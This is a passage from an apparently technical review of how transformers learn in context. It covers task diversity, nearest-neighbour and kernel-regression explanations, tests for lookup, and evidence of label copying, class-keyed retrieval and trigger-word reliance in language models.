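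The two accounts differ on whether generalising is a separate mechanism. Gibson and colleagues found two circuits that do different things, while Turnbull and Simon describe the general method as an early version of the memorising one. Both could be right about their own problem, since counting pairs in a Markov chain and fitting a line need different operations. Gibson and colleagues also found that a task recognition head can generalise if the task vector is large enough and training contains enough chains, so the two mechanisms aren't sharply distinct.

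#### Whether the general phase must end

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate when each method appears. Their training documents come from D topics, each a probability distribution over K words. For a new topic, the best predictor after t words is

probability of a word = (its count so far + 1) / (t + K)

The amount of data a model needs to learn this rule does not depend on the number of topics. To learn the topics themselves, it needs more training words than there are topic probabilities, roughly D × K for D topics and K words. With 8,192 topics and 64 words, that is about 524,000 words of training text. If there are enough topics, the model learns the general rule first and uses it until the training data reaches this size. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

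Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general phase must end as the data grows, unless something constrains the model. This seems to contradict the finding that, above the threshold Raventós and colleagues identified, training on more prompts made models more general. Both results could hold if limited storage constrained those models, or if they would have memorised their tasks after far more training.

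They also object to the word "memorising", because a model that has learned the topics has not stored the documents, and it predicts new documents on those topics well. The objection applies equally to linear regression, where the stored-task predictor can handle new prompts from its tasks but not a new task.

Ordinary overfitting can look similar. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved the training of a one-layer linear attention model exactly. The model's error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Each task in their set-up has only one prompt, so training on few tasks also means training on few prompts.

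### More tasks, or better-aligned ones

If the statistics of the training tasks matter more than their number, adding tasks should not always help. Letey and colleagues derive when it does, for a one-layer linear attention model. The error on test tasks splits into two parts:

error = (a part that depends on the test tasks only through their total variance) + (1/d) · trace(C_test K)

C_test is the covariance of the test coefficients. The matrix K has the same axes as the training covariance but in the opposite order, so the directions that varied most in training add the least error. K also depends on how well the model could estimate the training covariance from a limited number of tasks.

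When the test tasks lie along directions that varied little in training, training on more tasks can increase the error, because the model learns more precisely to ignore those directions. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) reports the same trade-off, in which specialising in tasks with a simple shared structure improves results on such tasks but makes the model less robust on others.

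Training on the test distribution is not always best. Letey and colleagues studied tasks whose variance falls off gradually across directions. With few training tasks, the error was lower when the variance fell off more steeply in training than in testing, because the model learned the most important directions well instead of all of them badly. This advantage shrank as the number of training tasks increased.

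However, covariance cannot explain the 120-degree result. A 90-degree cap is half the sphere, and reversing the sign of every task in it gives the other half. Squares and products of coefficients don't change when all signs are reversed, so their averages are the same over half the sphere as over all of it. The one-layer network that Kwon and colleagues analysed depends only on these averages, so training on half the sphere would produce the same network as training on all of it, and that network would succeed across the whole sphere. The deep transformers needed a wider cap, so they must have learned something else about the training tasks, such as which side of the sphere the tasks came from. This fits Turnbull and Simon's finding that transformers specialise through finer statistics, though their experiments did not involve caps.

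### From new tasks to new families

Nearly all of this evidence concerns new members of a family that training contained. A linear function from the far side of the sphere is still linear, and a new Markov chain still has ten states and a table of probabilities. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also proves that models can generalise to tasks with zero probability in training, but its proof concerns linear functions whose coefficients lie in a union of subspaces. The evidence refutes the idea that a transformer can only retrieve stored tasks. It does not refute family selection, because a model that fits any linear function by ridge regression will still fit a line to a parabola. Wang and colleagues saw this when adding linear training tasks, up to a million, did not improve performance on quadratics.

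Goddard and colleagues note that their shift is mild, since the inputs keep the same distribution and the outputs remain linear in them. They cite earlier work in which transformers failed when the inputs changed, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, and when the test coefficients were orthogonal to all those in training. They suggest that the orthogonal tasks were too dissimilar from the training tasks, because their inner product is zero. But the task opposite a cap is even less similar by that measure, with an inner product of −1. A better explanation may be that even a narrow cap contains tasks with some component in every direction, whereas tasks confined to a subspace give no information about the directions outside it.

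Still, the results suggest how a model might get from known families to new ones. For linear functions, one simple formula serves every task, and the network finds it before it has finished learning the tasks individually. The counterpart for curves would replace the product xᵢ · x with a more general similarity between inputs, k(xᵢ, x):

prediction = constant · Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

If k(xᵢ, x) is the sum of cos jxᵢ cos jx over several frequencies j, this formula fits any weighted sum of those cosines, given enough evenly spread inputs. A network trained on many families might learn such a formula before it learned a separate method for each family. It would then do well on any new family that the trained ones span, which family selection would not allow. To do well on families outside that span, it would have to adapt the similarity function k to the prompt.

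Turnbull and Simon believe that their account extends beyond linear regression but have not shown it. The nearest evidence comes from *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), which studies functions that apply a curve to one linear combination of the inputs. Here too, the new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks. Raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new tasks, both for a kernel method and for a model that learns its own features, though the kernel method also became less accurate on the training tasks.

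A direct test would vary the number of training families from a handful to several hundred, just as these experiments vary the number of tasks. It would keep the total number of prompts fixed and hold out families that lie outside the span of the rest. Once training includes enough families, the error on the held-out families should fall below that of the best trained-family fit. Zhang and colleagues saw no such improvement, but their largest set had only 16 base functions, while the thresholds for single tasks range from dozens to tens of thousands.

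The choice of families could matter as much as their number, as it did with the four corners of the tetrahedron. "Evenly spread" has a precise meaning for linear tasks, but Goddard and colleagues note that it is unclear how to measure similarity between tasks in general. The experimenter would also have to test the model repeatedly during training. If specialised methods can replace a general one, a model that fails on new families at the end of training may have succeeded on them earlier.

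## What counts as a nearest-neighbour shortcut

"Nearest neighbour" can refer to tasks or to examples. Given a long enough prompt, a model that has stored its training tasks makes predictions using the stored task closest to the one in the prompt. Nearest-example lookup needs no stored tasks and returns the output of the prompt example whose input is most similar to the query. If the function is 3x and the prompt gives its values at 1, 2 and 4, a model that retrieves a stored copy of 3x is right at every query, while lookup returns 12 for any query above 3.

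Lookup requires no knowledge of the function family, so it works to some extent on families that were not in the training data. A model that uses lookup can therefore appear to have learned a new family.

### Lookup, voting and kernel regression

Statisticians call lookup the one-nearest-neighbour rule. For a query x,

prediction = yⱼ, where j is the example with the smallest distance ‖x − xⱼ‖

The k-nearest-neighbour rule uses the k closest examples. It averages their outputs if these are numbers and takes a majority vote if they are labels. Kernel regression uses every example but gives more weight to the closer ones:

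prediction = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h), where h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very small h amounts to looking up the nearest example's output, and a very large h gives the plain average of all the outputs.

In the example above, the outputs are 3, 6 and 12. At 4.1, lookup gives 12 and the true value is 12.3, so a test there would barely distinguish lookup from the true function. At 10, lookup gives 12, but the true value is 30. Kernel regression with h = 1 is accurate between the examples, giving 8.85 at 3, where the true value is 9. But it also gives 12 at 10, because an average with positive weights can't exceed the largest output in the prompt.

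### How attention finds the nearest example

One round of attention can compute exactly this kind of average. Suppose the score of each example is β(x · xᵢ), where β is a number set in training, and all inputs have length one. Then x · xᵢ = 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2, so the attention weights are proportional to

exp(−β‖x − xᵢ‖²/2)

This is kernel regression with h = 2/β. As β grows, nearly all the weight moves to the closest example.

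Without the condition on length, an example that isn't the nearest can get the most weight. With inputs 1, 2 and 4 and a query of 2, the scores are 2β, 4β and 8β, so most of the weight goes to the example at 4 even though the prompt contains an example at 2. Theorists usually avoid this problem by placing all inputs on a sphere.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that gradient descent can find the lookup rule. Their prompts pair random points on a sphere with random labels of +1 or −1, and the training target is the label of the point closest to the query. The proof reduces training to two numbers, the sharpness β and a penalty that stops the query from attending to itself. Both grow without limit, and the training error goes to zero. In simulations with 16 to 64 examples, training from ordinary random weights also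 worked, though it took longer with more examples or more dimensions.

The trained layer still behaves like lookup on new inputs from the sphere, provided the outputs are limited in size and the query is clearly closer to its nearest example than to any example with a different output. Under these conditions, the guarantee covers prompts from any function family. However, it only ensures that the layer's answer is close to the lookup answer, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues also trained the layer to imitate lookup, so the proof does not show that models adopt lookup when trained on a different objective.

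Voting is harder for a single layer. Wu and Cao (2026) prove in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* that no fixed set of parameters lets one attention layer find the majority label among the k nearest examples on every prompt, for any odd k of three or more, when the prompt has at least k + 2 examples. A vote among the nearest three needs equal weight on each of them and none on the fourth, but attention weights fall off gradually. The layer can do it if it produces intermediate steps, picking the closest remaining example at each step and then masking it.

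### Kernel regression in language models

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models also predict by averaging the labels of similar examples. They represent the training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unobserved state determines each word, with one starting state per task. As the prompt grows, the Bayesian prediction approaches kernel regression on the example labels, except for an error that depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text as a whole. The theorem assumes that the task is in the mixture, so it does not cover unseen tasks.

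One test of this idea gave examples of positive and negative film reviews to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, the test used the attention on each example as a kernel weight and computed the resulting vote. The best head's vote matched the model's own prediction on 89.2% of reviews. Against the true labels, this head was right 86.4% of the time and the model 89.6%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 79% of reviews, so their mistakes do seem to be related.

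The match is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Some reviews are hard for any classifier, and the best of 448 heads will look good partly by chance. The head may also attend to positive examples because earlier layers have already judged the query to be positive, in which case the vote would result from the model's decision rather than cause it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression ignores the order of the examples, which affects real models, and doesn't explain why models tolerate random labels.

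Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, found similar behaviour when they gave language models up to 200 random numbers and read off the probabilities for the next one. The models raised the probability of values near those they had seen, as a kernel method does. A kernel with an adjustable width and shape closely matched the probabilities from Meta's LLaMA-2. But the researchers refitted the width and shape at every prompt length, so the full description takes more than two parameters. The task also has no query input, so it doesn't test whether the model can learn a function.

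### Why lookup fails in 20 dimensions

Finding a close neighbour becomes much harder as the number of input variables grows. In Garg and colleagues' set-up, inputs have 20 independent Gaussian coordinates, so a typical input has a squared length of 20, and two inputs are typically a squared distance of 40 apart. Among 40 examples, the nearest to a typical query is at a squared distance of about 20, which is about as far from the query as the origin is.

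For a random linear function with coefficients of variance 1, the expected squared difference between the outputs at two points equals the squared distance between the points. With 40 examples, the nearest one is about as far from the query as the origin is, so copying its output has an error of about 0.99, where 1 is the error of always answering zero, the function's value at the origin. Averaging the three nearest outputs reduces the error to roughly 0.7 because their individual errors partly cancel.

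Lookup improves very slowly with more examples and would need about 10,000 of them to halve its error. Its squared error on a smooth noiseless function in d dimensions eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of examples. Each further halving therefore takes about 1,000 times as many examples in 20 dimensions, but only 1.4 times as many in one dimension.

### Lookup can learn almost any function

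The k-nearest-neighbour rule can nevertheless be universally consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the number of examples, n, grows, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that this holds in any finite number of dimensions if k grows without limit but k/n goes to zero, as *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) explains. Taking k close to √n satisfies both conditions. *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?* (2011) notes that the result fails in some infinite-dimensional spaces. Pure lookup isn't universally consistent, because it copies any noise in the nearest output, but its predictions still converge to the true values when the function is continuous and the outputs have no noise.

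So nearest-neighbour methods do generalise to unseen families, sometimes well. For example, if a function jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.3 and 40 examples are spread at random between −1 and 1, nearest-neighbour lookup is wrong only for queries in a small gap around the jump, on average about 1 in 80. Its squared error is about 5% of the output variance, compared with 32% for the best straight line. A model trained only on lines would do much better on this task by using lookup than by fitting a line.

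Collins, Parulekar and colleagues observed this kind of transfer in trained attention in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024). They trained single attention heads on linear functions, simple ReLU functions or cosines of five variables, all with the same maximum steepness, and tested each head on all three families with 200 examples. Performance was similar for every pairing; for example, a head trained on linear functions predicted cosines well. Heads trained on cosines ten times too steep or too shallow did badly.

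In this set-up, training only chooses the width of the kernel. Collins and colleagues prove that the best width shrinks when functions are steeper or prompts are longer, and grows when the outputs are noisier. A head can transfer between families of equal steepness because it has learned nothing else about them. The transfer from linear functions to cosines looks like a success on a held-out-family test, but it works only because there were enough examples near each query.

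*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) studies transformers that learn to predict from simulated datasets. It proves that if the systematic error of such a predictor vanishes for a sufficiently rich class of problems, then in long enough prompts only the examples close to the query can affect its prediction, and the labels of distant examples could be almost anything. Fitting a straight line by least squares uses distant examples, which is also why it never learns a parabola. A method that eventually works for every family must therefore come to rely only on nearby examples, so doing this in a long prompt can't by itself count as a shortcut.

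### Why it can still be a shortcut

Nearest-neighbour lookup and least squares both eventually learn a linear function of 20 variables, but they differ in how many examples they need. At 40 examples, least squares has learned the function completely, while lookup has learned almost nothing. No realistic prompt could contain enough examples for lookup to match least squares.

Consistency also assumes that queries come from the same distribution as the examples. If the examples stop at 4, it doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction at 10, however many examples there are. To extrapolate, a learner has to find a pattern that continues beyond the examples.

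Lookup does not use evidence about the form of the function, such as whether the examples lie on a line. If the outputs at 1 and 2 were −50 and 700 instead of 3 and 6, it would still predict 12 at 4.1.

A better general procedure could try simple forms first and use nearby examples only when none fits. It would predict 30 for an input of 10 in the linear example and also learn the step function. It could be just as consistent as a nearest-neighbour rule.

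Lookup therefore seems best described as a shortcut when the prompt contains enough evidence for a better prediction and the model doesn't use it, so the same behaviour can be a shortcut on one task and the right method on another. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the labels were random and the target was the nearest label, so there was no further structure to find and lookup was the right method. Three noiseless examples of a straight line give enough evidence to predict other points on the line, so returning the nearest label would be a shortcut.

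### When the similarity measure is learned

So far, similarity has meant ordinary distance, but a trained network can measure it in other ways. Suppose the prompt labels 4 as "even" and 7 as "odd", and the query is 1,000,002. The nearest example by distance is 7, which gives the wrong label. If the network instead counts numbers as similar when they have the same remainder after division by 2, lookup gives the right label for every whole number. The network still copies a label from the prompt, but it generalises because of how it measures similarity.

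Han and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-J. They compared several similarity measures within the same kernel formula. On film reviews, two standard sentence encoders gave accuracies of 50% and 52%, about chance. Features from GPT-J's best head gave 79%, close to the 80.5% they report for the model in this comparison. But on a test of logical relations between sentences, the formula reached 97% with GPT-J's features while the model itself scored only 38%, so the formula doesn't describe what the model does on that task.

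A learned distance measure can also reduce the number of examples that lookup needs by ignoring input directions that don't affect the output. Collins and colleagues trained attention on functions of ten variables that depended on only two directions. For linear, quadratic and cosine functions alike, the head learned to measure distance mainly along those two directions. By the n^(−2/d) rule, halving the error then takes about twice as many examples instead of 32 times as many.

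A similarity measure fitted to the training inputs can fail on new ones. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attention layer whose inputs come from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors. Every vector in the set also appears in the prompt, so the layer only has to find the exact match for the query and copy its output. If the test replaces these vectors with new ones perpendicular to all of them, the layer spreads its attention evenly and does no better than guessing. Comparing the inputs by ordinary distance would still find the match. The same failure can occur without new directions, when the query points along the average of the training vectors.

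Whether learning a similarity measure counts as learning a new family depends on where the measure came from. If training contained many tasks about even and odd numbers, the network learned the measure from a family it was trained on, and it would fail if the labels depended on divisibility by 3. A network that could work out from the prompt which remainder determined the labels would be learning the structure of the task, even if its last step was to copy a label.

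For numerical outputs, a better measure isn't enough. No choice of positive weights that add up to one can turn 3, 6 and 12 into 30. Least squares is also a weighted sum of the example outputs, but its weights don't have to add up to one. For a line through the origin, the weight of each example is

x xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ²

At x = 10 the three weights are 0.48, 0.95 and 1.90, and the weighted sum is 30. Showing that a model uses lookup therefore requires knowing how the weights depend on the query and the examples, not just that the model combines the example outputs.

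### Testing for lookup

Four kinds of test can help identify lookup. The table compares lookup with a least-squares line through the origin on three of them, using the function 3x with examples at 1, 2 and 4. The fourth compares the model's error with that of a lookup baseline.

| Test | Lookup | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Query at 4.1, nothing changed | 12 | 12.3 |
| Query at 10 | 12 | 30 |
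| Output at 4 changed from 12 to 20, query at 4.1 | 20 | 18.5 |
| Output at 1 changed from 3 to 11, query at 4.1 | 12 | 13.9 |
| Example at 4 removed, query at 4.1 | 6 | 12.3 |

A lookup baseline applies nearest-neighbour lookup to the same prompts as the model. If the model does much better, it isn't simply copying the nearest output, but it may still be averaging several neighbours or using a better similarity measure. The baselines should therefore include voting and kernel regression with a well-chosen width, especially when the data are noisy. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected error of one-nearest-neighbour lookup as an upper reference for language models on numerical functions. According to its stated variances, the noise is as large as the variation in the function itself. Even copying a neighbour at exactly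 the same input would then give as large a squared error as always answering zero, so a model can beat this baseline without learning anything from the examples. Matching a baseline's average error is also inconclusive, so comparing the predictions query by query is more informative.

Queries far from the examples distinguish lookup from other methods most clearly when the model answers correctly, since an average of the example outputs cannot follow a line beyond the examples. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because the query may lie outside the range of inputs in training. The linear model of Garg and colleagues failed on inputs three times larger than usual, although it did not rely on lookup. If a model does rely on lookup, its wrong answer should stay near the output of the closest example, so this is worth checking.

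The slope of the predictions gives similar information without leaving the trained range. A small change in the query almost never changes which example is nearest, so predictions from pure lookup are flat nearly everywhere. Garg and colleagues found that, with at least 20 examples, their model's predictions rose most steeply in almost exactly the direction of the true coefficients, which rules out pure lookup. Predictions from kernel regression also have a slope, so a stricter test would check the slope's size as well as its direction.

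**Altered labels.** Changing the output of the nearest example can mislead in a short prompt, even though it seems the most direct test. In the table, both methods follow the altered output at 4, because that example also strongly influences the fitted line. Changing a distant output distinguishes the methods better, since only the least-squares prediction changes. In a very long prompt, though, any method that works for a rich enough class of functions would ignore distant outputs too. Altered labels may also produce a prompt that fits no function the model has trained on, so its response may not show how it handles ordinary prompts.

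**Removing the examples nearest the query** keeps the remaining examples consistent with the true function. Lookup then has to use the next-nearest output, which halves its answer in the table, while the fitted line stays the same. The control is to remove the same number of distant examples, because a shorter prompt makes most methods less accurate. If accuracy drops more when the near examples are removed, the model depends on them. That doesn't prove it uses lookup, because any learner would need the examples on either side of a jump in the function to locate the jump.

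To alter labels or remove examples, the experimenter must first decide which examples are near. If the experimenter uses ordinary distance but the model compares inputs by some learned feature, the test may change the wrong examples and miss the copying. For example, if the model compares numbers by whether they are even or odd, removing 7 would not affect its answer for 1,000,002, but removing 4, the only even example, would leave it with no even number to copy from.

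## Do language models copy the label of the most similar example?

In text classification, the correct answer is usually a label that already appears in the prompt. If the examples are film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the answer for the next review is one of those two words. A model could therefore answer correctly by copying a label from an example, whereas it could not get 30 by copying from example outputs of 3, 6 and 12. This means we can't tell from a high score how the model chose the label.

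### Random labels and the copying effect

Early results suggested that language models hardly use the labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) gave six language models prompts with 16 examples, drawn at random from up to 26 datasets. When they replaced the labels with random ones, scores fell by at most about 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. The examples still helped because they showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels to choose from and how to set out the answer. The models apparently recognised a familiar task, such as judging sentiment, and relied on what they had learned in training.

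But randomly drawn examples are rarely close to the query. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews, but filled each prompt with the examples most similar to the query, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. Random labels lowered accuracy much more than they had with randomly drawn examples. In one case, the query was a review that called a media player cool but not worth its price, and the closest example said that the player was not worth any price. GPT-J answered "great" when that example was labelled "great", and "terrible" when it was labelled "terrible". Lyu and colleagues called this the copying effect.

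To measure copying, they included the query itself among the examples. The table shows how often the model's answer matched that example's label.

| Label on the identical example | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| Both cases together | 82.3% | 88.0% |

The cases with an incorrect label are more informative, because a model that ignored the example would often match a correct label anyway. With ordinary examples, GPT-J misclassified about 16% of these reviews. When the identical example had an incorrect label, it misclassified 74%.

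However, any function gives the same output for the same input, so a learner that assumed the example labels were correct would return that label too. The comparison with similar but not identical examples is better evidence of copying, because two reviews can share most of their words even when their correct labels are opposite.

Whether a model copies seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the task. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) also tested eight models, with up to 40 billion weights, on prompts that included the query with an incorrect label. They counted a task as recognised if a word for it, such as "capital", ranked high when they decoded the model's internal state at a label. On recognised tasks, smaller models tended to copy the incorrect label, while larger ones more often answered from prior knowledge. On unrecognised tasks, such as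 sorting questions by type, larger models copied more, and the largest did so almost every time. When a model did not recognise the task and the prompt contained no similar example, it tended to repeat the first example's label.

This could explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels, since many of their tasks were familiar and few of their examples would have been close to the query. It fits less well with the results for GPT-NeoX, which is more than three times the size of GPT-J but copied more on a sentiment task.

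In long prompts, classification also depends heavily on similar examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, removed either the most similar or the least similar 10% of the examples from prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. In classification, removing the similar ones did far more harm. In mathematics and summarisation, it made little difference which ones they removed. The pattern remained when they replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Without replacements, removing the closest examples could have removed the correct label altogether, since some of the datasets have as many as 150 labels. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, likewise found that the gains from thousands of examples do not come from encoding many examples together, as one would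 expect if each answer depends on a few relevant examples.

Fine-tuning can strengthen the tendency to copy. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models fine-tuned with contrasting examples. It tested this by shuffling the labels so that no input kept its own label.

### Why "foo" and "bar" looked like learning

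*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition from task learning. A model can recognise a task from the example texts and the set of labels, without being shown which label goes with which text. Task learning means learning a new mapping from texts to labels using the example pairs.

To test for task learning, researchers replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary ones, such as "foo" for a favourable film review and "bar" for an unfavourable one. These words have no connection to the quality of a film, so a model that ignores the pairings can only guess. If the two labels are equally common, it will be right about half the time, and any higher score must come from the examples.

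Larger models score higher with arbitrary labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that switching to arbitrary labels reduced accuracy less in large models than in small ones, and interpreted this as evidence that large models learn the mapping from the prompt. In *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), GPT-J was close to chance with arbitrary labels, while a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters reached 83% accuracy on film reviews labelled "A" and "B". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified different attention heads for recognising a task and for learning one from the prompt.

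These models must have learned something from the pairs, but not necessarily a new function, because the reviews are still divided into favourable and unfavourable and only the names of the two classes have changed.

### A known concept with a new label

Wang and colleagues argue that the model uses a concept it already knows to find examples similar to the query, and then returns their label. This is lookup with a learned similarity measure, so two reviews with no words in common count as similar if both are favourable.

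Small GPT-2 models can learn this kind of lookup. In the first experiment, each input was one of five vectors from a long numbered list, and its label was the vector s places further down. With s = 60, for example, the label of vector 3 was vector 63. The shift s was fixed within a prompt but varied between prompts. To answer, the model had to find an earlier copy of the query and return the vector that followed it. Models trained on a wider range of shifts did better with labels they had never seen.

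The second experiment added a concept. The position of the label in the list was

floor(0.4 w · x) + s

where floor means rounding down, and w and s stayed fixed within a prompt. If w · x is 6 and s is 100, the label is vector 102. Computing w · x stands in for judging the sentiment of a review, and copying the label of an example with the same rounded value stands in for answering "foo". With about 50 examples, the correct label had nearly always appeared in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained three models, with shifts from 100 up to 200, 1,000 or 2,000. Only the model with the widest range did well on shifts of 3,000 to 3,100, where all the labels were new.

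They then tested the same models on prompts in which a quadratic function replaced w · x. The models failed even though the prompt usually contained the correct label, and the model trained on the most labels did no better than the others. Training on many labels had taught the models to use new labels, but not to work out classes defined by a new kind of function. A model that compares inputs by a linear score will group the wrong examples together when the classes depend on squares.

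A simpler explanation for part of the failure may be that fewer examples share the query's label when the function is quadratic. Unless Wang and colleagues rescaled them, the quadratic function's outputs spread about 1.4 times as widely within a prompt as the linear function's.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on vectors for random words from its vocabulary. A random linear map sorted these words into ten classes, each with its own label word. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing. In a retrieval version, the prompt repeated the same ten pairs 20 times, and accuracy was much higher. Llama-2-7B gave similar results. A GPT-2 model trained on the classification task learned it well, so Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama models' failure to the task being unfamiliar.

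The GPT-2 result supports this only if its input vectors had about as many dimensions as Llama's. Llama-3-8B represents each word by 4,096 numbers, so a linear map to ten classes has about 41,000 coefficients. Even an ideal learner would learn little about them from the 200 examples in the retrieval prompt. The near-chance accuracy could therefore reflect too few examples as well as an unfamiliar task.

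### Memory slots keyed by class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights classify short sentences with arbitrary labels. The prompts contained up to 12 examples, usually from two classes, such as sentences about food and sentences about animals. In Qwen3-4B, the process works as follows:

1. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. That position then works as a memory slot, with the class as its key and the label as its content.
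2. At the query, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare this class with the keys and collect the labels from the matching slots.
4. Later layers turn the collected labels into a prediction. About two dozen other heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

Gao and Gao tested what the keys contain by replacing one example sentence and keeping its label. Using a sentence from the other class lowered the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, mostly through its effect on the keys. Using a different sentence from the same class changed the odds by only about 8%. The model's answer depends on the class of each example and very little on its wording, which is hard to reconcile with copying the label of the single most similar sentence.

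Another difference from simple lookup, which needs only one matching example, is that this mechanism works much better when labels repeat. With one example per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time. With two it was right 60–80% of the time, and with six, 96%. Some early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and their signal helps switch the lookup on. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without repeated labels, the correct label became more likely. In small transformers they trained from scratch, such a switch formed only when retrieving a label from prompts without repeats was unreliable during training.

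However many examples the prompt contained, the model failed on some classes, such as whether some property of a word was odd or even, what its third letter was, and rules about digits. In these cases, Gao and Gao could not read the class from the model's internal state at the query with a simple linear test. When they wrote the class into the slots and the query by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the lookup could handle such tasks once it had the class.

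Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval and involves nothing like fitting a rule. They acknowledge that missing classes are correlated with failure but may not cause it. The number of examples may also matter, because twelve examples with two possible labels rule out all but about one in 4,096 wrong rules, which might not be enough if the learner considers a very large number of rules. Their results extend to models with up to 8 billion weights, but not to long tasks or instructions.

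### Is lookup by class a shortcut?

On the "foo" and "bar" task, looking up the label by class is the right method rather than a shortcut, because the prompt supports no better prediction. Someone who understood the reviews would also decide whether the new one was favourable and then check which label favourable reviews had received. The first step requires understanding, and the model learned to do it in training. From the prompt it learns only which distinction between the texts matters and which label goes with each side.

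A model could succeed with made-up labels by selecting a function family it already knows. The same sentences might differ in topic, language or sentiment, and the model can use the examples to identify which of these familiar distinctions determines the label. A harder test would give the label "foo" to favourable reviews of comedies and unfavourable reviews of dramas, so that neither sentiment nor genre alone predicts the label. It should also leave one of the four combinations of sentiment and genre out of the examples, because the model could otherwise copy the label of an example that matches on both.

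Copying the label of a similarly worded example is a shortcut if the other examples support a rule that gives a different answer. The random-label prompts of Lyu and colleagues show that similar wording strongly affects the answer, but they can't show that the model is taking a shortcut, because random labels follow no rule that it could have missed.

### Trigger words and prior meaning

A model can also rely on a word that happens to occur with one label, or on what it learned in training about the meanings of the texts and labels. The table shows which change to the prompt would reveal each behaviour.

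| Behaviour | Change that should alter the answer |
|---|---|
| Copying the nearest example | A new label on the most similar example |
| Lookup by class | A new label on any example in the query's class |
| Reliance on a trigger word | Adding the trigger word to the query |
| Reliance on prior meaning | New topics or label words, with the same task |

**Trigger words.** In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a neutral "trigger" word or sentence to the end of every example with one label, then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label. The larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, far below chance. On another set, the accuracy of Meta's OPT-13B fell from 96% to 75% with a trigger word and to 62% with a trigger sentence. Adding the trigger only to the examples made little difference, so accuracy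 didn't fall simply because the trigger made the examples less useful.

This behaviour doesn't require any single example to resemble the query. The trigger and the sentiment predict the labels in the prompt equally well, so the examples alone don't show which rule the user meant. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on triggers. Most of their comparisons support this, but on product reviews the trigger sentence lowered OPT-2.7B's score by 59 points and OPT-13B's by only 35.

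The meaning of the example texts can influence a model's answer. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-J to classify a news item about video games, whose correct label was "technology". The model answered "business" when most of the examples were related to business, and "sports" when most were related to sport. Both prompts contained the same labels in the same order, so the difference came from the texts. To correct for this, Jang and colleagues estimated how strongly the example texts favoured each label and divided the label's probability by that estimate. GPT-J's average score over 27 datasets rose from 0.48 to 0.60, and from 0.40 to 0.49 when the labels were arbitrary numbers.

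The meaning of the labels matters most when the examples contradict it. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the labels in all the examples, so that favourable reviews were "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the true sentiment for 92.5% of film reviews when the labels were normal and 47.4% when they were swapped, so it followed the swapped labels about half the time.

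Krishna Kumar concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot override the meaning of labels, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its swapped version, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures suggest that the examples and the label meanings had about equal influence. On sentiment tasks, one swapped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so longer prompts might have shifted the balance further toward the examples.

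Gao and Gao measured the influence of label meaning and the influence of the examples separately, and also found them similar in models of 3 to 4 billion weights. Among Qwen3 models, the influence of label meaning was 1.03 times that of the examples at 0.6 billion weights and 0.73 times at 8 billion. Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster.

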